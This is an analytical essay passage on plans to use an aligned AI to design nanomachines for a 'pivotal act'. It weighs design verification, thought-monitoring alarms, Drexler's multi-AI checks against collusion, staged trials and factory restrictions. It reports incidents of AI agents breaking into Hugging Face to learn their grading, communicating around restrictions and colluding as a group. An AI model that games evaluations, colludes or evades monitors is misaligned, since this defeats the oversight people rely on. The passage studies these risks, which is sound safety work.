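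The main reason for reassurance about the models of 2026 is that their capabilities are limited. A plan that relies on nanotechnology needs an AI without those limits, so only the weaker reasons for reassurance would remain. Experience with earlier models would also count for less, because an AI able to design a nanofactory would be far more capable than any of them.

An Anthropic employee who posts as evhub (2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that future ones were still a serious worry. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a more powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Better methods could arrive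 before the AI does, and a group planning a pivotal act would be depending on that.

People would also have to check the designs. Inspecting a machine of a billion atoms at one atom per second would take 32 years and would not reveal what the machine does. Software could check whether the parts fit together and the bonds looked stable, but it could not easily rule out extra functions, because nobody can write down every harmful thing a machine might do.

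The users could ask for a design that people can understand, such as one small unit repeated many times, with each unit tested separately. Phoenix's factory mostly follows this approach. Such a machine might be slower or heavier than the AI's best design, but reviewers would have far less to understand. A machine that had to navigate outdoors would be harder to simplify, because its behaviour would depend on what it encountered.

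### Safeguards and how they could fail

Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes several ways to make the AI safer by limiting what it thinks about or does. Builders could prevent it from modelling other minds in detail, have it try to do only a bounded amount, or penalise it for having large effects on the world. A pivotal act has a large effect by definition, so an AI with a strict penalty on large effects would refuse to carry one out. Its users might avoid this problem by having it produce only a design and deciding for themselves whether to build the machine.

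In Yudkowsky's version, the AI thinks only about nanotechnology and its one intended use, and an alarm goes off if it starts thinking about people or other AIs. He says researchers should then end the whole line of research, because if they only stopped that thought and carried on, they would eventually miss one. An alarm that caught 95 per cent of such thoughts would have only a 36 per cent chance of catching twenty in a row. He expects even this arrangement to fail, but thinks it has better odds than the alternatives.

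Limiting an AI to nanotechnology could fail because the work may require reasoning about people. An AI could design a purifying membrane without thinking about people, but it would probably have to think about them when designing machines to work among them, since some might want to stop the machines. The most capable AIs today have also learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they know a lot about minds before anyone gives them a task. AlphaFold shows that a narrow program can excel at one scientific problem, but a developer who had to build a narrow nanotechnology designer from scratch might well finish after rivals with general models.

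Drexler offers a different answer, which doesn't require anyone to trust a single AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed dividing large jobs among many systems with separate tasks, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates the idea. The process is much like the way human organisations already work. Several AIs compete to propose and criticise plans, people choose a plan with advice from other AIs, specialised systems carry out the steps, and others monitor progress and report back.

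The AIs might cooperate to deceive people, but Drexler argues that designers can make this very difficult. They can use many systems that differ in their training and aims, restrict communication between them, give each one only the information its task needs, and reset them between tasks. They can also design the process so that one honest critic is enough to expose a deception. A system considering whether to lie would then have to guess what the others would do, without being able to ask them.

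Yudkowsky replied that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to stop them from finding a way to cooperate. Drexler answered that he needs only at least one arrangement to work, whereas his critics have to show that every arrangement would fail, and nobody has published an explicit argument for that. Drexler's logic is stronger, but a group about to rely on one particular arrangement needs evidence that it works, and the lack of a general disproof is not such evidence.

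Events in 2026 give some evidence about weaker systems. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions. In a post for the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) add that groups of agents chose leaders and some sacrificed themselves for others.

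These incidents do not refute Drexler's proposal, because the agents came from one company and could talk to each other, and he lists similarity and free communication among the conditions that make collusion easier. But the incidents show that restrictions on communication can fail in practice. If agents will accept losses for the sake of a group, designers also cannot count on self-interest to make one of them stop colluding.

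Honest critics can also share a mistake. If they all learned from the same simulated chemistry, they might all approve a tool that would tear up its workpiece. Only an experiment would expose the error, which is one reason to combine this arrangement with staged trials.

A careful group would begin by testing single parts in a vacuum, then whole machines in sealed chambers, and only then a small number outside. A machine with no sensors or computer cannot detect a test and behave better during it, so its trials are more trustworthy than tests of an AI. But a design could contain a part that acts only in certain conditions, and the group would miss it unless the trials reproduced those conditions.

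Trials also cannot rule out very rare failures. If a billion machines all passed a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a billion, which would mean up to three million failures among 10¹⁵ machines. This might not matter if the failed machines simply stopped, but it would if they could no longer respond to a command to stop. Moving outdoors in the last step would also expose the machines to conditions that no chamber fully reproduces.

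*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* warns that people committed to a pivotal act might be inclined to do whatever the AI said was necessary, including giving it physical abilities they would otherwise have refused. It considers building nanomachines one of the most dangerous things to ask of an AI, and so a poor choice for a first attempt by one that may be only partly aligned. A deadline would add to the danger, because each extra trial would give rivals more time.

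Safeguards can also be built into the factory. One is to make it depend on outside supplies that are hard to get in order to copy itself. A factory that needed only electricity and natural gas or propane would be easy to supply, because those fuels are sold almost everywhere. It would be much easier to control if it needed a complicated molecule made by a few chemists, such as CBN's single-use tools.

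This safeguard would slow the factory's growth, which is a problem for a group in a hurry. It could also fail if somebody used the factory to make the missing ingredient, or built a second version that didn't need it. A machine that can build complicated molecules on command is a good tool for both, so the restriction would have to cover what the factory makes as well as what goes into it.

Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that factories could be restricted to a limited range of products that excludes weapons. This would help against ordinary criminals if they could not alter the controls or build an unrestricted factory. The restriction is hard to combine with a pivotal act, because machines that impose one group's decision on everyone else are very much like weapons. The group would need an exemption, and anyone who stole its factory or its instructions would get the exemption too.

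### If nanotechnology is only a stand-in

Defenders of these plans often reply that nanotechnology is only an example. They argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would find another decisive technology if molecular machines turned out to be too difficult.

This reply defends the warning about hostile AI well, but it helps a rescue plan less. A rescuer needs a method that is decisive and fast, does limited harm, and lets its users check what they are doing. Nobody can say how long an unnamed technology would take to build, whether it could be tested in stages, or who would have to agree to it. Without nanotechnology, the plan depends on the general claim that great intelligence leads to powerful inventions. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't imply that one of those inventions would arrive in time and be safe to use.

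Many possible technologies improve the odds, but most of them would share the same obstacles, as Drexler's ten motor designs might. They would need an AI that people could trust, new equipment, time for testing and the consent of whoever controlled the project. If the chance of meeting those shared conditions were 20 per cent, the plan's chance of success could not exceed 20 per cent, however many candidates there were.

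An agreement between countries not to build catastrophically unsafe AI might serve the same purpose and be easier to achieve, if each country could check that the others were complying. Better sensors and tamper-proof marks on computer hardware, which belong in the first two rows of the table, could help with the checking. But countries would still have to reach the agreement, and these devices would do nothing about a country that refused to sign it.

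Drexler prefers a defensive plan. He would use AI systems with bounded tasks to design and test protective measures, and put these in place before anyone had an AI strong enough to overcome them. He expects that some extraordinarily capable technologies could be ready quickly, so his proposal may still depend on advanced manufacturing. But the defenders would work mostly in places they already controlled, and they could start with ordinary factories and replace the equipment as better versions became available. They would still have to answer Yudkowsky's question about what protects everyone when a much stronger AI appears six months later.

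The aligned AI could also work on alignment directly. Without any new machines, it could presumably do much of the research that Arbital's example leaves to scanned researchers. Yudkowsky wants to avoid this because the AI would have to think about minds and deception. People might also be unable to tell a sound alignment argument from a clever false one, whereas they can test whether a bearing turns. This advantage of nanotechnology is greatest for single parts on a laboratory bench and smallest for machines released outdoors.
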